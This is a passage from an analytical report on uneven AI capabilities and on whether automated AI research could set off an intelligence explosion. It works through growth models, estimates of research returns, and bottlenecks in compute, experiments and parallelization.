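Researchers can test for transfer by training a model in one subject and examining it in others. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-14B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on mathematics alone. Its average score in mathematics rose from 28 to 54 per cent. It also improved from 30 to 41 per cent on a programming test, from 43 to 58 per cent on graduate-level science questions, and from 10 to 28 per cent on a conversational question-answering test.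 The effect on other tasks depended heavily on the training method. When Huan and colleagues instead taught the model to imitate a stronger model's detailed solutions, its average on tasks that need little reasoning fell from 46 to 21 per cent.

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reported less encouraging results. It compared 18 open models before and after reinforcement learning. On average, accuracy rose by 2.9 percentage points in the subjects used for training and fell by 3.2 points in others. A few models whose accuracy changed by more than 20 points strongly affect these averages. Training in mathematics helped with programming, and vice versa, but neither helped with legal, medical or financial questions.

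A controlled experiment suggests one reason. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small model on 5,000 prompts each. They trained one copy on mathematics, using a program to check its answers, and another on open-ended conversation, using a separate model to score its replies according to what people tend to prefer.

| Training | Mathematics | Programming | Conversation |
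|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% |
| Mathematics | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% |
| Conversation | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% |

The last column shows how often a judge preferred the model's replies to those of a reference model. Mathematics training greatly improved programming but improved conversation only about half as much as conversation training did. More surprisingly, the model trained on conversation became almost as good at mathematics as the one trained on mathematics. Conversation training is unlikely to have taught it much new mathematics, so it had probably learned the mathematics in pretraining, and either kind of training made it use that knowledge more reliably.

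*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) supports this explanation. Models improved at mathematics, programming and science, which are common in pretraining text, when they trained in other subjects. Logic puzzles, simulations and work with tables are rarer in that text, and models improved at them mainly by practising them directly. Transfer may therefore be weakest in fields that people have written little about.

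Training in one subject can also make a model worse at another. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model and one of Google's Gemma models on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved and the other got worse. Cheng and colleagues think reinforcement learning makes a model favour the strategies that earned rewards. This helps on new tasks where those strategies work, but hurts on tasks that need a strategy the model now seldom tries. After training, the Qwen model used an average of 2.7 strategies per question, down from 3.2.

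These experiments used fairly short training runs on open models much smaller than the leading ones. Companies that train far larger models on many subjects together may get more transfer. Still, the results suggest that a breakthrough in mathematics would spread readily to programming and much less readily to law or medicine.

### Famous proofs and easy questions

Mathematics was the most striking example of uneven progress in 2026. In *A beginning for mathematics*, Litt (2026) recalls that three years earlier AI systems could not reliably add two numbers. In the autumn of 2026, an OpenAI system solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a million-dollar prize question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. In November, Claude and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. They wrote the proof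 in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

That same month, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) introduced a test of 544 questions that most people find easy. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also grouped the questions into sets of four close variants and calculated how often a model would answer every variant in a set correctly on each of four tries. On this stricter measure, the five best models averaged 86 per cent. Across all 18 models, 73 per cent of the wrong answers involved visual perception, where extra reasoning helped much less than it did with text.

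The exam exaggerates how often models fail at easy tasks, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. Individual volunteers answered 91 per cent of the original questions correctly, so on a single try the best models were more accurate than a typical person.

The models' mistakes, however, were concentrated in particular questions, which the models tended to get wrong repeatedly. A model with an independent 97 per cent chance of getting each answer right would get 16 in a row right only 61 per cent of the time, but the actual figure was 86 per cent. A company could not remove such errors just by running the model again and taking the most common answer.

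AI's weaknesses have also changed. In 2018 Dafoe thought AI was close to superhuman at recognising images but unable to answer simple common-sense questions. His example was the Winograd schema, a sentence such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", where the reader must work out what "it" refers to. Ho and colleagues think OpenAI's o1 and o3 models would probably get nearly all the questions right on WinoGrande, a large, later benchmark of such sentences. This suggests that how easy people find a task is a poor guide to when AI will master it.

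### Is AI research like mathematics?

AI with uneven abilities might still become broadly capable if it is strong in an area that helps it improve at others. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, argues that AI research is such an area. AI has done best at mathematical problems with a precise question and a checkable answer, solving them through persistence and by connecting ideas from different fields. Patel thinks much of AI research is made up of such problems. His example is the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which researchers introduced in 2017. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, believes people could have invented it two years earlier because the main ideas were already known.

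In an essay quoted by Patel, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argues that mathematics is more than proof, and that there is "currently very little evidence" that AI systems can "ask powerful questions" or discover deep new fields. Litt, by contrast, assumes that AI will soon be superhuman at most or all aspects of mathematics. *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (Braverman, 2026) calls on mathematicians to decide for themselves what their subject should become instead of waiting to see what AI does to it.

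Patel largely accepts Ord's description of current AI but thinks it matters less outside mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, so inventing group theory was more valuable than settling many minor conjectures. AI companies mostly want methods that make training cheaper or models more capable, even if nobody understands why they work. A machine that tried thousands of ideas and kept the successful ones would therefore be more valuable to them than to mathematicians.

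This reply to Ord works well for small, measurable improvements but is weaker for choosing what to measure, which is one of Ord's powerful questions. Checking an idea can also be harder in AI research, because a training method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, and finding out takes compute. If Patel is right despite this, AI could become broad indirectly. Systems that are good at well-defined problems would automate AI research and then develop the abilities they lack. Patel expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030.

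### One agent, many services or a team

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler proposed that advanced AI might be a large collection of services, each of which does a limited task such as translating a document, designing a component or testing a program. Some services would help to develop others. Together they could do everything a general agent could, without any single system that pursues its own long-term goals across all these tasks. On this view, capabilities would arrive one by one, and a country or company could have some services and lack others.

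So far, the market has moved only partly in Drexler's direction. Companies sell many specialised products, but Epoch AI observes that the leading developers mostly build models meant to do everything. If thousands of services rely on one general model, an improvement to the model can improve them all at once, but a flaw in it can also spread to all of them.

A team of agents can achieve more than a single agent by dividing up a job or making many attempts at it. In tests by Cheng and colleagues, an untrained Qwen model succeeded in 3.8 per cent of its attempts at BoxNet puzzles. With 1,024 attempts at each puzzle, it solved 34 per cent of them at least once. If every attempt at every puzzle had an independent 3.8 per cent chance of success, it would have solved practically all of them. Copies of one model tend to fail at the same things, so a larger team does not automatically have a wider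 range of abilities. Many attempts are also useful only if something can pick out the correct one, as Lean can for a proof.

Some systems are still narrow. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins and has changed biology, but it cannot write a letter. Robotics is also still fairly specialised. *How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed?* (2026) notes that developers often tune a robot's control system separately for each benchmark, so a robot that does well on one may not do well on another. A specialist system could be strategically important without affecting a general capabilities index, and a government that watched only the index could miss it. Epoch AI now also calculates separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and hacking.

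### When AGI is a useful concept

According to Dafoe, AGI is a more useful concept for strategy if the abilities it covers come as a bundle, if that bundle is transformative, and if it arrives early compared with other transformative capabilities.

The evidence only partly supports the first condition. Mathematics, programming and some kinds of science seem to improve together, but this group of skills is narrower than the full range of human abilities. Training in mathematics helps less with conversation and may not help with legal or medical work at all. Vision is less reliable than reasoning about text, and robotics still depends heavily on training for particular tasks.

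A smaller set of skills could still meet the second condition. If skill in mathematics and programming is enough to automate AI research, AI could transform the world even while it remains poor at counting coffee mugs. Otherwise, AI might need to handle physical work, or judgement in fields where answers are hard to check, before it had effects as large.

The third condition depends on the definition of AGI. On a strict definition, which requires expert ability at virtually every cognitive task, AGI would probably arrive late, after AI had already changed hacking, software and much of science. A government that waited for this kind of AGI before acting would then miss several of the changes it most needed to prepare for. On Dafoe's looser definition, which requires broad reasoning but not expert skill, today's best models arguably already qualify.

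## Could AI that does AI research set off an explosion of progress?

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that could far surpass people at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

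Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that progress could slow down even if AI took over every part of AI research, because each improvement might be much harder to find than the last. Whether an explosion happens depends on how much further progress each improvement makes possible. Researchers since Good have tried to define that quantity well enough to measure it.

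### Returns on reinvested intelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky popularised the term "recursive self-improvement" in 2001, and later argued that the central question was how much an AI would gain each time it used its increased intelligence to improve itself further. Suppose an AI's first round of self-improvement adds ten points to some measure of its ability. If each later round adds half as much as the one before, the AI will never gain more than 20 points in total, but if each adds 1.2 times as much, it will have gained about 260 points after ten rounds.

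Bostrom's *Superintelligence* expressed a similar idea as a ratio:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort put into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. While people do the design work, optimisation power grows only as fast as they can hire colleagues or find better tools. Once the AI does most of the work, it rises with the AI's own intelligence, and improvement speeds up unless recalcitrance rises at least as fast. The ratio of the two quantities clarifies the disagreement but doesn't settle it, because nobody has a unit for either one.

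### The growth model

Economists have a similar model with quantities that they can at least roughly estimate. Chan and colleagues use a version of it that descends from work by the economist Charles Jones in 1995:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of AI software. If a new algorithm achieves the same result with half the compute, A doubles. dA/dt is the speed at which A rises. E is the amount of research labour, and λ (lambda) measures how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling them makes progress only about 1.4 times as fast, because some researchers duplicate each other's work. β (beta) measures how quickly good ideas become harder to find.

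Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate:

growth rate of A = E^λ ÷ A^β

If the number of researchers stays the same and β is 1, the growth rate halves every time software quality doubles. The growth rate stays steady only if human researchers become more numerous or more productive.

Full automation changes this because better software then supplies more researchers. If AI does all the research and a new algorithm halves the compute that each AI researcher needs, the same computers can run twice as many. E is then proportional to A, which Chan and colleagues write as E = kA, where k is a constant. They reach the same equation when better software makes each AI more capable instead of cheaper to run, but only by assuming that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to the efficiency of training. They call that assumption potentially questionable. Substituting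 kA for E gives:

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ−β)

Here c is another constant, equal to k^λ. Researchers usually compare λ and β using the ratio r = λ/β, called the returns to research effort. When r is above 1, the exponent is positive and the growth rate rises as software improves. When r is exactly 1, progress continues at the same exponential rate, and when r is below 1, the growth rate falls. In Bostrom's terms, λ describes what extra optimisation power achieves and β describes how fast recalcitrance rises.

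The model leaves out compute and data as separate inputs, though either could hold progress back. It also captures little of what Good meant by intelligence. Ord (2026) observes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that if A measures efficiency, the equation describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour. He regards this as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making their successors smarter, and presumably would whenever that was more productive.

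### From today's pace to ten times as fast

To see how quickly progress could accelerate, Chan and colleagues averaged estimates from three areas of AI research, which gave λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Because λ exceeds β by 0.39, each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes about 76 per cent as long. Recent estimates suggest that better software currently doubles training efficiency about every 4.5 months, so Chan and colleagues used that figure for the first doubling.

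| Doubling | Time it takes (months) | Total time so far (months) | Pace afterwards, compared with today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.3 times |
| 3rd | 2.6 | 10.5 | 2.3 times |
| 5th | 1.5 | 14.0 | 3.9 times |
| 7th | 0.9 | 16.0 | 6.6 times |
| 9th | 0.5 | 17.2 | 11 times |

Progress becomes more than ten times as fast as today during the ninth doubling, after about 17 months. A year of progress at today's rate would then take about five weeks, and software would be 512 times as efficient as at the start.

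After that, the equation soon becomes implausible. If every doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the one before, an infinite number of doublings fits into about 19 months. Software would reach physical limits long before doubling infinitely many times. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, assumes that efficiency could rise by 6 to 16 factors of ten after full automation before reaching effective limits. In the example, software would gain the first six factors of ten in less than 19 months. The calculation is therefore more useful for showing how acceleration might begin than where it would end.

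The 17-month figure also depends on the sizes of λ and β, not just their ratio, r. If both were half as large, at 0.70 and 0.505, r would be unchanged, but the difference between them would fall to 0.195 and reaching a tenfold pace would take about 32 months. This matters because the data do not determine λ and β separately. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas economists normally assume λ is at most 1.

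### What happens if r is below 1?

Suppose instead that λ is 0.7 and β is 1, so that r is 0.7. Each doubling then takes about 23 per cent longer than the last. If the first doubling again takes 4.5 months, software doubles three times in the first 17 months, and by then progress has slowed to about half its original pace. Nine doublings take nearly nine years.

Both calculations start from today's pace, so they leave out any jump when a company first puts automated researchers to work. That jump could matter more than the value of r. With λ at 0.7, a hundredfold increase in labour would immediately multiply the pace by 100^0.7, or about 25, and Chan and colleagues' estimate of millions of automated researchers implies an even larger increase in labour.

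| Case | Pace at the start, compared with today | Doublings in about 17 months | Pace at the end, compared with today |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 1.39, no jump | 1 | 9 | 11 times |
| r = 0.7, no jump | 1 | 3 | 0.5 times |
| r = 0.7, hundredfold increase in labour | 25 times | 15 | 1.1 times |

In the last case, progress slows from the first day, yet software improves more over 17 months than in the accelerating case. An r below 1 therefore rules out a self-sustaining explosion but not a burst of very fast progress. The hundredfold case is generous because it adds researchers without adding compute for their experiments. It still shows why a government should want to know both how large the initial jump would be and whether progress would accelerate afterwards.

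### How researchers estimate r

Nobody can observe fully automated AI research, so researchers estimate r from research done by humans. If progress is steady, the growth of research effort must offset the increasing difficulty of finding ideas, and r equals the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of research effort. For example, if software quality doubles three times while research effort doubles twice, r is 1.5.

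In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) compared how fast software improved with how fast research effort grew in several areas of machine learning and computer science, measuring effort by the number of human researchers. They found that software had probably improved faster. They concluded that the first systems able to automate all of AI research might produce dramatically more advanced AI within months, even if computing power stayed fixed.

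*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. It measures research effort by counting published papers in each field, and combines the counts with existing estimates of how fast software improved. The central values range from 1.2 to 1.9, with language models the highest. The 90 per cent interval for language models is 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for the other two fields, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, both include values well below 1.

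These results make an explosion plausible, but they are weaker evidence than three independent estimates would be. Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of software improvement for each field, not yearly figures, so they had to assume that the rate was constant. They also used much the same approach as earlier work, so a flaw in that approach would affect all the results.

A second method gave a lower estimate. Ho and Whitfill looked at OpenAI's inputs from 2022 to 2025, when its spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. They gave compute two-thirds of the weight because it made up roughly that share of research spending. With that weighting, total research input grew about 3.2-fold a year while software efficiency grew about threefold, which gives an r of about 0.96. This method counts the people and machines that build the models, but it ignores the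 ideas OpenAI gets from outside.

Several of the known errors would make estimates of r too high:

- Compute grew quickly throughout the period that the data cover. Some of what looks like software progress may have depended on that growth, and would be slower if compute were fixed.
- Some algorithms are much better than older ones only in very large training runs. The transformer, for example, gives large gains when developers use a lot of compute and fairly small gains when they use little.

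Other errors would make the estimates too low. Most studies measure only pretraining and miss improvements in later training or in the tools that developers connect to a model. Language models also use ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, which owe a lot to work on computer vision. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than research at AI companies, so including it in research effort would lower the estimated growth in effort and raise r. Counting researchers also treats them as interchangeable, but even a very large number of mediocre scientists might not replace one genius. If smarter AI can make discoveries that a larger number of AIs could not, existing estimates understate the value of improving capability.

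The equation may also not hold during an intelligence explosion. Economists developed it for economies in which research effort and productivity grow by a few per cent a year, and an intelligence explosion would involve growth many times faster. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that additional researchers help only if they can divide the work into useful separate tasks, without duplicating each other's work, and combine the results. The standard equation doesn't include this limit, so it predicts that enough researchers could make any amount of progress in an afternoon.

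Ho and Whitfill add that if the supply of compute for experiments stays fixed, one standard correction divides r by three, which would put all their estimates below 1. They think new experiments would now be more informative than analyzing old data further. One proposal is to give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and see how much each group discovers.

Existing estimates are reason to take an explosion seriously, but they cannot show that it is more likely than not. They also concern full automation, which has not happened. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that today's feedback loop is still too weak to sustain acceleration by itself, although it seems to be getting stronger.

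### How quickly can one generation follow another?

The growth model treats improvement as continuous, as if each discovery immediately made every AI researcher better. In practice, a company has to design, train and test a new system before that system can work on its successor. Ord calls the length of each cycle the "generation time" and shows that it greatly affects how explosive growth can be.

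Suppose an AI starts with an ability of 1, and each generation adds the square of its current ability. If a generation takes six months, its ability goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and then 1,806 in two years. That growth is enormous but finite. Under the continuous version of the same rule, ability reaches infinity after six months, when the step-by-step version has only doubled.

For ability to grow without limit by a fixed date, an AI must pass through infinitely many generations before then, so generation times must shrink towards zero, and fast enough that the total time stays finite. If the first generation takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into two years, and ability grows without limit even if each generation adds the same small amount. If the second generation instead takes half a year, the third a third of a year, the fourth a quarter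 and so on, the total time has no limit, so ability never becomes infinite by any date, however much each generation adds.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. AI might redesign the software tools around a model in seconds, but improving pretraining takes months, and inventing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. The quick improvements affect only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so they would probably run out unless the slower ones continued too. In the 17-month example, the ninth doubling takes about two weeks, much less than a large training run takes now.

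He therefore suggests that an explosion might go through several phases. Progress would begin at its human-driven exponential rate. As AI took over more of the work, generation times would fall and the growth rate would climb. Once generation times reached their minimum, progress would be exponential again, but much faster. Eventually AI would approach the limits of its hardware, algorithms or data, and growth would level off.

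An explosion of this kind would be hard to recognise while it was happening. Suppose a measure of AI ability grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after. That is faster than exponential growth, but the pattern could continue forever without reaching infinity at any date. Nobody could tell from a few months of measurements whether growth would eventually reach infinity, because that depends on its whole future course. An r above 1 is evidence for an explosion, but r could fall later. Ord suggests that governments might require leading companies to report their generation times, particularly for pretraining and reinforcement learning.

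Ord's argument mainly concerns the most extreme outcomes. Steady progress at ten times the human pace would still produce a decade of advances every year. In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in July 2026, Ord said that recursive self-improvement probably won't lead to an intelligence explosion, but he thinks even a constant speed-up could be dangerous.

### Slower loops through chips and the economy

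AI can also increase the number of AI researchers by improving the hardware they run on or making more of it. If that number equals the available computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software, twice as many equally good chips can run twice as many researchers, even if the algorithms don't improve.

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff worked out a simple version of this loop in 1985. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and AI takes over the research that makes them faster. After the first doubling, the AI researchers think twice as fast and need only one year for the next. The one after that takes six months, then the next takes three, and the whole infinite series takes four years. The example is more useful for explaining the mechanism than for predicting dates, because sustaining chip progress has required ever more researchers and money, and a factory cannot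 switch to a new kind of chip in a few days.

AI could affect hardware in two ways. It can design better chips for existing factories, and Google already uses AI for some of this work. AI and robots could also build more factories, power stations and chip-making machines. Chip design is mostly digital, although someone must still make the chips. Expanding production would probably take longer because it requires moving materials and constructing buildings. Chan and colleagues focus on software because a company can use a better model almost immediately, whereas new hardware can require years of manufacturing and construction.

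These loops could still decide whether an explosion happens, because they reinforce the software loop. Cunningham and colleagues describe a way to combine the loops' effects. For each link in a loop, they take the percentage by which one thing rises when another rises by 1 per cent. They multiply these numbers around each loop, then add the results for all the loops. If the total is above 1, AI can keep accelerating without outside help.

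Suppose that a 1 per cent improvement in software speeds up further software research by 0.9 per cent. This loop is too weak to sustain the pace, so progress gradually slows. Suppose also that the better software earns its developer 0.4 per cent more revenue, which the developer spends on 0.4 per cent more compute, and that every 1 per cent of extra compute speeds up research by 0.5 per cent. The loop through revenue adds 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, which brings the total to 1.1, so progress accelerates, though only as fast as the developer can obtain the compute.

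*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) presents a full economic model of such linked loops. In the model, research in one field makes research in others more productive, and higher output funds more research everywhere. Growth becomes explosive if these effects together outweigh diminishing returns. In a simulation based on recent AI trends, automating all software research and only 5 per cent of the work in other sectors brought the model economy to a mathematical singularity, where growth becomes infinite, within six years.

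Six years is not a forecast of when this would happen, and the economy could not actually become infinite. The more useful result is that modest automation outside software can contribute a lot when progress in each field speeds up the others. Davidson and colleagues also found that tasks which resist automation need not prevent an explosion if AI takes over the remaining tasks quickly enough. Their model therefore weakens the argument that an explosion won't happen because r is slightly below 1 for software alone. This kind of explosion would probably take years and involve visible investment in factories and equipment, so outsiders would have more warning than if it happened entirely inside one company's data centres.

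### Would an explosion be broad?

Faster progress in AI research would not necessarily spread to everything else AI does. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as making training more efficient, from broad ones that affect the wider economy. The feedback loop depends only on the abilities that help AI find better algorithms. Those could improve very rapidly while AI's skill at running a hospital or negotiating a treaty improved much more slowly.

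Ord makes a similar point about measurement. An AI that was perfectly reliable at a fixed set of computer tasks would have an infinite average time between failures, but it might still be poor at learning from a few examples or at tasks outside the set. Even unlimited computing power might not help much with work whose results nobody has a clear way to score.

Automated researchers could then work on the abilities that AI still lacked, as Patel expects. If AI learned poorly from small amounts of data, these researchers could test thousands of possible fixes on a computer, but in fields such as medicine they would still have to wait for slow experiments.

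## What could slow or stop that feedback loop?

AI research depends on experiments too. A company that suddenly had millions of automated researchers would have the same number of chips for testing their ideas. It would still have to wait for training runs to finish, and some of the work might need people. The growth model does not include these limits.

### Can better thinking replace experiments?

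Experiments already use most of AI companies' research computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research and development compute for experiments and 10 per cent for the final training runs of its products. If every promising idea needs a large test, extra researchers would mostly wait for chips. But better researchers might choose their experiments more carefully, or learn as much from smaller ones.

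Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If researchers' wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of compute, σ is the percentage by which a cost-minimising company raises its ratio of compute to researchers. When σ is above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, and plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarce input holds everything back. The standard formula, with equal weight on each input, is:

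research effort = (½K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

K is compute for experiments and L is research labour. The table keeps K at 1 and increases only L.

| Research labour | Research effort if σ = 0.5 | Research effort if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 1.998 | 266 |

With σ at 0.5, adding researchers can at most double research effort, however many are added. A software-only explosion would then require good ideas to become easier to find as software improved. If they did, even a fixed team of human researchers could set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). With σ above 1, an explosion remains possible if r is also above 1.

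Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their 27 observations each cover one company in one year, with figures for staff, wages, the price of compute and the size of training runs. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over this period, so how far companies shifted towards compute should indicate how well it replaces researchers.

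Their first calculation used raw compute and gave a σ of 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes. The second used the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, and gave a σ of −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that compute and labour cannot replace each other at all.

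The results differ because the price of a unit of compute fell, while the price of a frontier-sized experiment rose even faster than wages. In both calculations, wages made up a shrinking share of costs. If companies spend a growing share of their money on compute as it gets cheaper, they are probably using it to replace labor, but if they spend a growing share on experiments as these get more expensive, they probably can't do without them.

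How much compute limits the feedback loop depends on whether useful experiments must grow along with frontier models. Suppose a company's research compute and its largest training run both grow tenfold. The company can run ten times as many experiments if the old size is still informative, but no more than before if each experiment must be a fixed fraction of the size of the largest run.

Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu point out that if raw compute were the right measure, adding the size of training runs to the calculation should not have changed the result, but it did. The calculation based on frontier experiments also has a serious weakness. They lacked yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training, which effectively means that the number of frontier experiments never changed. The estimate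 for OpenAI in 2024 implies about nine times as much compute for experiments as for final training, although the two figures may define research differently.

Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have historically made experiments need less compute, so the same chips can run more of them. That helps if researchers can keep using the same kinds of experiments, but it helps less if they must test ideas at the frontier, because the company will use the same efficiency gains to train a better model with all its chips. Better extrapolation from small experiments is a more promising solution. If a test at a thousandth of the frontier size predicts the full-sized result, a company can run a thousand times as many tests. Chan and colleagues report that some extrapolations from very small experiments already work, and further research might improve them.

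Even if compute limits progress, software can keep advancing as companies add chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months. That growth is not guaranteed. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

### Work that AI cannot do

A related limit comes from tasks that AI cannot speed up. Computer engineers use Amdahl's law to calculate how much faster a program will run if they improve only part of it, and Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies it to science:

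overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − f + f/S)

Here f is the share of the work that AI accelerates and S is how many times faster that share becomes. If a project takes researchers 100 days and AI does 90 days' worth of the work 20 times faster, that part takes 4.5 days. The other 10 days are unchanged, so the whole project takes 14.5 days, which is about seven times faster. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 10 days, so the speed-up can't exceed ten times.

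| Share of work accelerated | AI 20 times faster | AI infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 6.9 times | 10 times |
| 95% | 10.3 times | 20 times |
| 99% | 16.8 times | 100 times |

Raising the automated share from 90 to 95 per cent therefore achieves slightly more than keeping it at 90 per cent and making the AI infinitely fast. This is the best reply to the argument from Amdahl's law, because the share has been rising quickly. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reports that AI completed 26 per cent of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1 per cent in March. If AI did that 26 per cent instantly and gave no help with the rest, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. But that ceiling could soon be out of date.

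The formula also assumes that the mix of tasks stays the same, which Duraisamy acknowledges is a simplification. Researchers could reorganise their work around what AI does well, for example by running many cheap tests instead of relying on an expert's judgement. The argument is stronger for unavoidable tasks. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 still fails some research debugging problems that experienced people solve in hours or days.

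Software can have the same kind of bottleneck. If two parts of a training process each use half the compute and AI improves only one, the total compute needed can't fall by more than half. Some parts also have little room for improvement. A program that already uses 50 per cent of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves the parts it is good at improving, and progress then slows until it can improve the rest.

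### Waiting for training runs

Training runs can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. A company that needed a full three-month run for every new generation could produce at most four a year, however good its researchers were. This is one reason Ord doubts that the time between generations can shrink towards zero.

Eth and Davidson argue that more efficient algorithms could shorten training runs, though the company would have to give up some of the improvement in each model. If algorithms become eight times as efficient, a 90-day run gives a model the equivalent of eight times as much training. A run of about 23 days gives it only twice as much, but the company can start on the next generation about two months sooner. Companies can also improve an existing model repeatedly after pretraining, as they already do with reinforcement learning.

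Nobody has direct evidence of how far either method can go. Long training runs could prevent AI from advancing many generations in a week, but progress over a year could still be very rapid if each generation were much better than the last.

### Answers that are hard to check

The internet's limited supply of text matters less for AI research than it might seem, because AI can generate new data by trying out changes to a model and measuring the results. Cunningham and colleagues cite work suggesting that most algorithmic progress has helped models learn more from the same amount of data. They also cite Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, who argues that "most algorithmic progress is data progress". In Millidge's view, much of the improvement that researchers credit to clever algorithms came from better data, and some of those gains cannot be repeated. For example, a company benefits only once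 from filtering the rubbish out of its training text.

Later training may depend less on a fixed stock of data, since AI could help design new tasks and ways of scoring them. This would help less in fields where answers are hard to check. People also struggle to write useful examples for a system that is already better than they are. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that automating AI research is not sufficient for general superintelligence. If good feedback is scarce outside software, AI research could be automated without leading to general superintelligence.

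### Too many researchers at once

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), Phil Trammell of Epoch AI explains why unlimited researchers could not all work usefully at once, contrary to the growth model's assumption. His example is a factory that makes robots. No number of engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them in sequence.

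He proposes that useful research effort equals whichever is smaller, the supply of researchers or the amount of work that current tools can divide up and recombine. If a company can run 20 million AI researchers but coordinate only a million, the other 19 million add nothing. The outcome then depends on how quickly the coordination tools improve:

- If they improve at least as fast as the supply of researchers grows, the standard prediction of an explosion is unchanged.
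- If they improve more slowly than that, but faster than the technology as a whole, an explosion still happens but takes longer.
- If they improve only fast enough to support steady exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it keep rising.

An r above 1 would therefore no longer be enough to predict an explosion.

AIs that do research should be easier to coordinate than human researchers, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and share their notes instantly. Trammell expects this to produce a large one-time gain. But copies also have the same blind spots. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr. Developers could eventually train more varied AI researchers, but today copies of a model are much less varied than a human team of the same size.

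A little evidence comes from NanoGPT, a small language model that volunteers compete to train as quickly as possible. Cunningham and colleagues report that people's work on it costs about $2,500 for each 1 per cent gain in speed. In a single run, an AI agent found its first improvements more cheaply, but its gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending. *Does AI speed up research?* similarly estimates that in March 2026 agents could find improvements worth about a week of a professional's work, but that running an agent twice did not produce two weeks' worth. These findings are about agents from early 2026, and newer ones may run out of ideas less quickly. Trammell proposes measuring the limit directly by giving increasingly large groups of agents the same problem for a fixed time.

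### Ideas that work only at large scale

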